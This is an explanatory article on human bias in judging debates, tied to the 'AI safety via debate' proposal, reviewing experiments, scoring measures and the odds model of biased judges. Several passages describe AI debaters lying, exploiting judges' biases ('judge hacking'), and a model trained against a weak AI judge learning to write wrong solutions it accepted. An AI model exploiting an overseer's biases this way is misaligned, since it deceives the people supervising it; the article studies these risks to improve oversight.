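# Human bias in judging debates on contested and probabilistic questions

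## What judging a debate involves and what counts as bias

Research on debate judging examines how people decide between two opposing arguments, and when and in which direction they err. Usually, two debaters defend opposing answers to a question and a judge gives the verdict. The verdict depends on the arguments, but also on the judge's prior beliefs, whom the judge trusts, how closely the judge reads and how well the judge handles probabilities. Psychologists and legal scholars have long studied these influences. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began to do so more recently, because some hope to use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

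*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives an example in which two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Red says that it shows a dog and draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. Blue says that it shows a cat and marks a pointed ear in the same spot. Red objects that part of a cat's head would then have to be beside the ear, where there is only brick. Blue answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but that patch is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

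The judge in this debate sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel of the photograph at the end. Those pixels are the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie, so the judge has to weigh everything else. Before anyone speaks, the judge already has some credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) that the animal is a dog, called a prior belief. It is perhaps 50 percent, or higher for someone who thinks that people photograph dogs more often. Each statement is then a reason to raise or lower the credence, and the judge must decide by how much. The floppy ear counts for little, since a liar could have drawn the same rectangle. The missing edge counts for more, because Blue has no reply to it. Finally, the judge turns the credence into a verdict, which doesn't show how confident the judge is, since a judge at 55 percent and a judge at 99 percent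 both say "dog".

Without Blue, the format becomes consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge can question the adviser but has no opponent to point out flaws in the argument. A judge who believes every adviser will score 50 percent, which makes consultancy a useful comparison. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both formats with non-expert judges on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft and black-hole imaging. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the debaters and the adviser. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent under debate but showed no real change under consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started well below 50 percent, so it had more room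 to rise.

### Bias and noise

Bias is error that tends in the same direction across many judgements, so averaging those judgements does not remove it. A single wrong verdict is not enough to show bias, because judges also lose track of the argument, misread sentences, or guess. If such mistakes favour each side equally often, they are noise and average out over many judgements.

Suppose that each judge is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 101 such judges is right about 98 percent of the time. If a shared bias lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Irving and Askell use Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result on majority votes, to make the general point that voting can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones and make weakly bad judgements worse.

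*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates directional error. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side also used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by playing on the reader's reliance on early information, arguing at greater length, using jargon or including logical fallacies. Sometimes the side accusing the true culprit used the style, and sometimes its opponent did. Verdicts moved towards whichever side used it, by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

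The judges drifted towards one side, whereas mere confusion would have moved their verdicts towards chance. Because the style helped true and false accusations alike, an accuracy score averaged over both cases could have missed the effect completely. The 8.6-point effect needs some caution because it comes from rhetoric already screened for persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way.

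A judge can also hold a prior belief without being biased. Someone who remembers Concorde should need more than a few short paragraphs to conclude that nobody ever built a supersonic airliner. The belief becomes a bias when it distorts how the judge reads the arguments, but this is hard to distinguish from reasonable reluctance to change one's mind.

### Settled, contested and probabilistic questions

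Whether anyone can detect a bias depends on the question under debate. Bias is easiest to detect when the claim is categorical (something is or is not so), the evidence settles it, and nobody has a stake in the answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, used physics puzzles of this kind in 2019. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. People find this confusing, but an experimenter can mark their verdicts right or wrong.

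A contested claim is one on which people hold strong opposing beliefs, whether or not the evidence settles it. The claim that human activity has caused most of the recent warming of the climate is contested, although the evidence settles it. Whether the law should permit assisted dying is also contested, and it has no agreed answer. The subjects on which people feel most strongly, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an agreed answer. Without one, an experimenter can tell that a debate changed the judges' beliefs but not whether it brought them closer to the truth. Carro and colleagues faced this difficulty when choosing their topics, and they settled on obscure technologies, which gave them clear answers and judges with weak prior beliefs.

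Probabilistic claims state how likely something is. A dry day does not refute the claim that there was a 70 percent chance of rain. A judge who hears one forecaster defend 70 percent and another defend 40 percent has to decide which number better fits the evidence. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate among experts on whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are "probably equal" (roughly, whether a computer that can flip coins is no more powerful than one that cannot). The lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge believed the liar. This was a single debate, and it is unclear whether the word "probably" contributed to the misunderstanding.

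A question is contested if people disagree about the answer and probabilistic if the answer is a probability, so it can be both. For example, many people hold firm and opposing views on how likely it is that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and a careful answer is still a probability. Even a conclusive discovery about the origin would not show which probability had best fitted the earlier evidence.

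### The debate proposal of 2018

AI researchers became interested in judging debates because of a problem with supervision. Developers train language models partly by having people rate which answers are better and pushing the model towards answers of that kind. This works as long as the raters can tell which answers are better. Barnes and colleagues compare raters who can't to a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has an incentive to be lazy and wrong in ways the layperson won't notice.

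*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard it is for people to supervise a machine doing them. In the easiest cases, people can perform the task themselves and the machine imitates them. In harder cases, people cannot perform the task but recognise success when they see it, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In still harder cases, they recognise a bad answer only once someone has pointed out the flaw. But the alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so someone has to be free to answer the criticism, in a debate that continues with replies to each reply.

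Two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so the rules force nobody to lie. (Many later experiments assign the sides instead.)

The 2018 example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, and the next one would have given reason to reconsider. The debate therefore continues until one agent has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to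 decide sooner. The agents never list all the considerations about beaches and prices, but if both are skilled and each pursues its best line of argument, the outcome is evidence about the lines they left out.

A counting problem shows how a weak judge could settle a question that is much too hard for the judge to answer alone. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number and below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again points to the faulty part, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that last number is prime.

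Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H stand for a judge with limited time and q for the question. In a debate of two statements, the first speaker wins under optimal play if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning that there is an opening statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with the first speaker. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP. If the debaters play optimally and the number of statements grows polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge in this theorem is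 an algorithm that always judges the small final step correctly.

Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the hope that, for human judges, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they state as their central claim. If so, agents trained to win should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They treated the claim as empirical and offered a first test without people. An image classifier acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying agent announced their digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9 percent of the images.

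The remaining errors are instructive. With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered. The lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9: it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. An opponent who is looking for a win will find the errors that lean one way, which is why bias worries debate researchers more than noise does. (Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right now has a name, judge hacking.)

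Irving and colleagues noted that people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have no argument that can change the judge's mind. They took the complexity result to indicate that this bias matters little once judging performance is above some threshold, but they left open whether people are above it.

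### The judge as an amplifier

Irving took up that question the following year with Amanda Askell. They argued that debate could move a verdict toward the truth or away from it, depending on the judge. Some judges have biases but will set them aside once someone points them out, and others can check facts but do not know where to look. An honest debater can help both kinds reach verdicts they could not have reached alone. But if a judge gladly accepts whatever supports an existing prejudice and resists being told that the evidence for it is bad, the best strategy is to appeal to that prejudice. The verdict then ends up further from the truth than the judge's answer to a direct question would have been.

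On this account, debate amplifies a strong judge's strengths and a weak judge's weaknesses, which suggests that it works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

Irving and Askell did not put much weight on the model, and called it "only intuition". The region between failure and success might be so wide that many judges fall within it, where debate works sometimes but not reliably. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. And if there is a single threshold, nobody knew whether people are above or below it.

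In the first attempts to find out, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI in late 2019 used smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates did not work reliably. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team then changed the rules, aiming for judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. A judge who falls short under one set of rules may do better under another, so a threshold based only on the judge's ability is incomplete.

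Recent work with AI judges (language models in the judge's role) partly supports the amplifier idea. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when it started from the true belief and lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it started from the false one. These shifts are small, and they show debate amplifying a starting belief rather than ability. Other models did not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it started from false beliefs. The study's human judges, who were wrong more often than right at the start, also moved towards the truth.

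There is less support for the idea of a threshold on a single scale of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five strong models with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate helped in three pairings and made no difference in two, and the AI judge's ability did not predict which. The predictors were whether the critic was better than the AI judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the AI judge checked the critic's claims or merely summarised them. The study had only five pairings and involved no people, but its results suggest that the gap between judge and debater, and what the judge does with an argument, matter more than the judge's ability alone.

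Debate still depends on people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the conditions for debate to succeed. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased judgement and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

Irving and Askell left experimenters with one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Because it is about the winning strategy, this question is much harder to answer than whether judges usually get the answer right. Honest debaters may beat a random set of opponents only because most people are unpractised liars, who might start to win with practice. Carro and colleagues gave each debater a fixed statement to defend, and Liu and colleagues told theirs which style to use. Both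 experiments measure how judges respond to particular arguments, but neither team searched for the argument that would win over a given judge.

Training can teach a model to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, provided that the critic kept to a word limit. To study the same question with human judges, an experimenter needs problems whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not. Irving and Askell put known answers first among their criteria for a test.

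## How experiments measure a judge's bias

An experiment on debate judging needs questions with known answers, a record of what each judge believed beforehand, and enough verdicts to distinguish bias from chance. Much of the method comes from reading-comprehension experiments, in which two debaters who have read a short story argue about its plot before a judge who has not. Researchers call the general approach sandwiching. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it as testing whether a non-expert can do as well as an expert with the help of a debate.

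### Choosing the questions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, gives nine criteria for questions in debate experiments. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false answer must be plausible, or honest debaters will win even with a poor judge. The debaters must know more than the judge. A complete argument for the right answer must be longer than the debate allows, or one debater could write out the proof. The judge needs some facts to check, because a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. The debaters should not show signs of lying that a machine would not give, such as hesitation or tone of voice. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. Two further criteria are optional. The questions can target a known bias, and ideally they resemble real questions that people might want an AI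 system to help with.

These criteria conflict. The question must be easy enough for experts to agree on the answer but hard enough that the judge can't guess it. Irving and Askell considered debates about gambles, which would test well-known biases in reasoning about probability, but a short calculation settles many gambles and leaves the liar without an argument. Their game with the hidden photograph of a dog or cat meets most of the criteria but is quite unrealistic. A judge can also easily spoil it by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, which soon reveals who is lying.

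The number of verdicts an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. An experimenter needs about 250 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 84 and 74 percent accuracy. Few experiments with human judges have had that many.

### Before the debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had each judge state a probability for both answers before reading any argument. In 91 percent of the debates, these probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent, because the stories were fictional and the judges had no basis for preferring either answer. This rules out prior knowledge as the reason for a right verdict, but it also means the experiment could not show how a strong prior belief affects a judge. Measuring that effect requires judges who start on both sides, so Carro and colleagues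 arranged for about half of theirs to begin with a false general belief about the topic.

Experimenters can also establish a baseline by having judges answer without a debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. The wording evidently gave the answer away sometimes, so assuming a baseline of 50 percent would have overstated the debates' effect by ten percentage points. But this baseline is only a group average, so experimenters can't use it to tell which judges changed their minds.

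Asking the same judge twice does reveal that, but random changes in the answers can look like an effect of the debate. Suppose judges guess at random before the debate, ignore it, and guess again. A quarter of them will go from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong, although the debate had no effect. If the experimenter looks only at those who started out wrong, their accuracy will seem to rise from 0 to 50 percent. Some judges therefore need to answer twice with either no debate or a different format in between.

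Experimenters next assign sides so that exactly one debater is right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true. Khan and colleagues therefore had their AI debaters argue both sides and averaged the two win rates. Otherwise, a debater that happened to be assigned the easier answers would look persuasive.

Experiments also need to assign judges fairly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose the 51 debate judges for their thoughtful engagement from 68 people who had already judged consultancies. Part of debate's advantage in that experiment may therefore come from better or more practised judges. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so nothing could carry over from one debate to the next.

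### Running the debate and the comparison

Khan and colleagues showed every debate to their AI judges twice, the second time with the debaters' positions swapped. If the verdict changes, the AI judge was responding to position. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98 percent confident. A person can't read the same debate afresh, so experimenters randomise the positions for human judges, and about half of them see the true answer first. The judges may still prefer whichever answer comes first, but this no longer favours the true or the false answer overall, and comparing the two halves shows how strong the preference is.

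Other precautions control for length and for accidental clues about who is lying. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument and lone advisers to 300, so that judges read the same amount in both formats. Michael and colleagues noticed that the lying debater often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy because the judge in consultancy also hears from someone who has read the story. If judges do better with debate, the opposing speaker is a likely reason. But the comparison works badly when the judge is credulous. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge that Khan and colleagues used believed the adviser about 90 percent of the time. Since the adviser is right only half the time, such a judge can't be right more than 60 percent of the time, however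 good the evidence. Credulity doesn't limit accuracy this way in debate, because the judge hears two speakers who contradict each other. Some of the gap in accuracy between the formats may therefore come from the judge's credulity.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a stricter comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers do not respond to each other. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge. Before training, the judge was equally accurate in both formats. After training, it was more accurate with models trained to debate each other than with models trained as advisers, so hearing both sides can't fully explain debate's advantage. Training against an opponent seems to have produced more useful arguments, at least for the AI judge in that experiment.

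When the debate ends, the judge gives a verdict and a probability, and the experimenter has to make honesty about the probability worthwhile. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who says 50 percent at once scores −1. One who says 95 percent loses only 0.07 if right and 4.32 if wrong. Over many debates, nobody can improve this score by overstating or understating a belief.

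Incentives strongly affect how willing judges are to commit to an answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges answered on a seven-position slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the payment scheme rewarded abstaining when judges were less than 60 percent sure, and this threshold later rose to 75 percent. Among judges who had just read the first arguments, abstentions rose from 6.8 to 26.1 percent after the change, and wrong answers fell from 20.4 to 13.3 percent. Differences in confidence between two experiments may therefore partly reflect how the judges were paid.

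### The measures

Accuracy is the number of right verdicts divided by the number of all verdicts. It can stay the same while many judges change their minds, so researchers also count reversals. Let RW be the number of judges who go from right to wrong (harmful reversals), WR the number who go from wrong to right (helpful reversals), and N the number of all judges. Then

change in accuracy = (WR − RW) / N

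If 20 of 100 judges switch from a wrong answer to the right one (WR) and another 20 switch from right to wrong (RW), accuracy does not change. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used, leaves out judges who kept the same answer and compares the two kinds of reversal with the formula (WR − RW)² / (WR + RW). With 30 helpful and 15 harmful reversals, the result is 5. If both kinds were equally likely, a result at least that large would occur about one time in forty.

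Reversal rates can mislead readers who overlook the denominator. In one group of judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 8.6 percent of all debate sessions ended in a harmful reversal. But the judge started with the right answer in only 64.2 percent of the group's sessions, and about 13 percent of these ended in a harmful reversal.

Reversals miss smaller movements, such as a judge who stays wrong but becomes less sure. Rahman and colleagues measure these with the truth-aligned confidence shift, which they describe as a change in confidence weighted by correctness. One way to write it is

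shift = s₂k₂ − s₁k₁

where k is the judge's confidence from 0 to 100, s is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the numbers stand for before and after. A judge who goes from wrong at 70 to wrong at 40 moves by +30. One who goes from wrong at 70 to right at 60 moves by +130, so a few reversals can dominate the average.

A calibration curve shows whether confidence is deserved. The experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, for example 70 to 80 percent, and plots the share of right verdicts in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

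ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number of verdicts. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the calibration error was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancy. Debate judges tended to be underconfident when they reported confidence below 90 percent. Above 90 percent they were overconfident, and those who claimed at least 95 percent confidence were right 88 percent of the time.

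A judge can be well calibrated without having learned anything. Someone who answers "50 percent" to every two-choice question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are right. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities that judges gave during the debates, the judges who had listened to AI debaters were the best-calibrated group, apparently because so many of them stayed between 50 and 60 percent.

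The Brier score reflects both calibration and information. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the judge gave an answer and o is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A judge who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues report 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, so their consultancy judges did worse than if they had always said 50 percent. The confidence scale may partly explain this. Those judges first chose "true" or "false" and then stated a confidence from 0 to 100, and someone who chooses "true" with a confidence of 20 presumably does not mean that the claim is 80 percent likely to be false.

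If mistakes are costly, an experimenter can keep only the confident verdicts and see how good those are. For a threshold τ,

selective accuracy = right verdicts with confidence of at least τ / all verdicts with confidence of at least τ

Accuracy after filtering should be reported with coverage, the share of verdicts that remain, because discarding almost all verdicts can raise accuracy. With a confidence threshold of 75 percent, Khan and colleagues kept 65 percent of the human verdicts on their debates, and 94 percent of those were right. Filtering by confidence worked in that experiment because the judges were unsure when they were wrong. A shared prejudice could make judges confident in wrong verdicts, and the filter would then keep those verdicts.

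### Telling skill from a lean

All these measures mix how well a judge can tell true claims from false ones with how readily the judge says "true". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. In the simplest version, how plausible a claim seems to the judge follows one bell curve for true claims and another for false claims. The curves overlap and have equal width, but true claims seem more plausible on average. The judge says "true" whenever a claim's plausibility exceeds some cutoff.

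Let H be the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and F the share of false claims that the judge calls true. The function z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The distance between the two curves is d′, which is zero when the judge can't tell true from false at all. The position of the cutoff is c, which is zero when the judge has no lean, negative when the judge leans towards "true", and positive when the judge leans towards "false".

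Suppose a judge says "true" to 80 of 100 true claims and to 50 of 100 false ones. The judge is right about 80 true claims and 50 false ones, so accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65 percent. H is 0.8 and F is 0.5, which gives d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −½(0.84 + 0) = −0.42. The judge has some ability to tell true from false and a clear lean towards "true".

Suppose a second judge says "true" to 65 of the true claims and 35 of the false ones. Accuracy is again 65 percent, but d′ is 0.77 and c is 0. The first judge is slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but leaning toward "true" cancels that advantage. With a neutral cutoff, the first judge would be right about 66 percent of the time. The lean therefore lowers accuracy by little more than one point, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss it. The loss is larger when more of the claims are false. If 150 of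 the 200 claims were false, the first judge would score 57.5 percent and the second would still score 65.

The same method can measure biases other than a lean towards "true". For position, H becomes the rate at which the judge sides with the first answer when it is right, and F the rate when it is wrong. For prior beliefs, the experimenter can count how often the judge accepts claims that fit them, and for trust, how often the judge believes an adviser.

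Debate researchers have mostly reported accuracy and calibration, but d′ and c can sometimes be calculated from their figures. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right 74 percent of the time when an AI adviser argued for the right answer and 87 percent when it argued for the wrong one, so they believed the adviser in 74 percent of the honest cases and 13 percent of the dishonest ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.24, a mild lean towards disbelief.

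A judge's lean toward accepting or rejecting claims can be justified. Someone who knows that most claims of a certain kind are true has good reason to accept new ones readily, and a judge who has caught an adviser lying has good reason to be more reluctant. An experimenter can therefore call c a bias only after establishing which cutoff was right for the questions asked. This is easy when half the claims are true and the judge knows it.

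### Lessons from the reading-comprehension experiments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and to support each argument with short quotations. The 194 judges had unlimited time to read the question and both answers, then 90 seconds to read the story and any other material they were given. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations helped judges, but adding the arguments didn't help them further. Without the group that saw quotations but no arguments, the researchers might have credited the arguments with the improvement.

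The writers had not responded to each other's arguments, so Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the original incentives, judges were right 72.2 percent of the time after seeing the counter-arguments and 74.8 percent of the time when they saw no arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments had learned so much from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the debaters. They hid the story and let judges see only the debaters' quotations from it, which were marked as genuine. They also let judges ask questions and prolong the debate, so that a liar could never count on having the last word. The debaters were mostly members of a university debating team. Accuracy was 84 percent under debate and 74 percent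 under consultancy, although the debaters had revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The design also differed from Parrish and colleagues' in several ways, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from hiding the story.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, generated up to 16 versions of each argument, and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time under debate and 78 percent under consultancy. Letting the judges ask questions made no difference, which suggests that questioning mattered less in the earlier design than it had seemed to.

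Genuine quotations seem to explain much of debate's success in these experiments. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge was less accurate without the quotations, and more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Similarly, the human judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments had benefited from quotations but not from arguments. We can't assume that debate's success on these stories carries over to judges who distrust the evidence itself, because their task is harder than that of judges who start with no opinion and receive verified evidence.

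### Weak debaters

A judge's weakness causes errors only when somebody exploits it. Suppose that a judge falls for impressive jargon in 30 percent of the debates in which a liar uses it. If liars use jargon in one debate out of ten, the weakness causes errors in 3 percent of debates, and a small experiment will miss it. Once liars discover the weakness, they will use jargon every time, and the error rate will rise to 30 percent even though the judge has not changed.

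Michael and colleagues saw something similar. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40 percent of the time, while dishonest AI advisers (GPT-4, in 2023) did so only 13 percent of the time. Someone who had tested only the AI advisers would have concluded that people are hard to deceive. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to defend, so they had to rewrite the instructions to make the models argue properly.

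A weak honest debater makes a good judge look bad. Michael and colleagues examined every debate that a judge got wrong. In 46 percent of them the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge overlooked a clear argument (a debate could have several faults). They attributed only 8 percent to rhetoric and style, but they classified only about two dozen debates, and did so in hindsight.

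Accuracy at a single level of debating skill is therefore hard to interpret, so it is better to vary the skill and see whether accuracy rises or falls. Khan and colleagues did this with AI judges. Accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as lone advisers became more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate on such questions, but the study increased persuasiveness by picking the best of several attempts. A debater trained against one judge for a long time may find tricks that this selection would not turn up.

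### Disputed answer keys

Every measure above except the count of changed minds depends on an answer key, and the key can be doubtful even for questions about fiction. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters thought the official answer was entirely arguable in 10 percent of cases and more likely wrong than right in another 3 percent, so the researchers estimated the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent. They told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. This rule is sensible for a test, but it means judges must partly guess what the writer thought.

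Judges are harder to score on contested questions because the answer key may itself be disputed. Rahman and colleagues started with claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They had a language model screen the claims against six criteria, most of them from Irving and Askell's list, and kept 121. One claim was that "stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread". Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as minor. A judge who distrusts the journals could also object that the score measures agreement with the journals.

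Random mistakes in the answer key make the results less precise, while mistakes that favour one group's beliefs can make a bias appear where there is none. For example, two groups might each be right about 70 of 100 claims. If the key is wrong about ten of those claims, and all ten mistakes fit the first group's beliefs, the first group might give the key's wrong answer on nine of them and the second group on only two. Measured against the key, the first group would then score 78 and the second 64, although they are equally good judges.

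Experimenters can measure some biases without knowing the right answer. For example, swapping the order of the arguments should not change a verdict. Irving and Askell describe a study in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers who had advertised jobs, randomly giving each résumé a name that sounded white or African American. The names affected whether employers replied, which showed bias even though nobody knew which applicants deserved a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such a test, because an argument against a candidate based on their name might look openly racist when stated. However, people judging a debate about résumés would know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers in the original study.

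## How prior beliefs change the weight a judge gives an argument

Most judges in the reading-comprehension experiments started without an opinion, but people who judge a contested claim usually have one. This prior belief rightly sets the judge's starting credence, but it may also change how much weight the judge gives each argument. An experimenter looking for bias has to separate these two effects.

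### The odds model of a judge

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

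An argument has a strength of 8 if the judge would be eight times as likely to hear it when the claim is true as when it is false. An argument of strength 1 is worthless, and one below 1 counts against the claim. An unbiased judge multiplies:

odds after = odds before × LR

Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 0.25, and then hears an argument strong enough to multiply those odds by 8. The odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a 67 percent chance, so the judge should now side with the claim.

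To describe a judge who shrinks unwelcome evidence, we can add a weight w to the logarithm of the evidence:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + w × log(LR)

An unbiased judge gives every argument a weight of 1, while a biased judge gives a lower weight, w, only to arguments that don't fit the prior belief. If w is 0.5, an argument of strength 8 counts only as √8, or about 2.83. The odds become 0.25 × 2.83 = 0.71, so the judge ends at 41 percent and the verdict flips. A debater would need an argument of strength 16 to bring this judge to 50 percent, but only strength 4 for an unbiased judge.

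Two judges can disagree after the same argument without either being biased. An unbiased judge who starts at 5 percent and hears the argument of strength 8 reaches only 30 percent, and is right to keep rejecting the claim. Carro and colleagues found that debates between AI systems helped judges more when the judges started with less confidence, which is also unsurprising.

The weight matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it is in any debate. Suppose one judge starts out 20 percent confident in a claim and another 80 percent, and both hear an argument of strength 8 for the claim and an equally strong one against it. If the judges are unbiased, the arguments cancel out and neither judge moves. If each halves the weight of the argument against their initial view, the first falls to 8 percent and the second rises to 92. Psychologists use the term polarisation when the same balanced evidence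 moves people further apart.

### The death-penalty experiment

To look for polarisation in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students read a card giving the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well done and how convincing each study was, and how far it had changed their views, all on scales from −8 to 8.

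Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the results alongside their own repetition of the procedure with 118 people online. These are the average ratings of how convincing each study was:

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, Guess and Coppock | 4.0 | −0.1 |
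| Opponents, Guess and Coppock | −1.5 | 0.7 |

People accept evidence that fits their view and discount equally good evidence that does not, a pattern Lord and colleagues named biased assimilation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation across the four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*.

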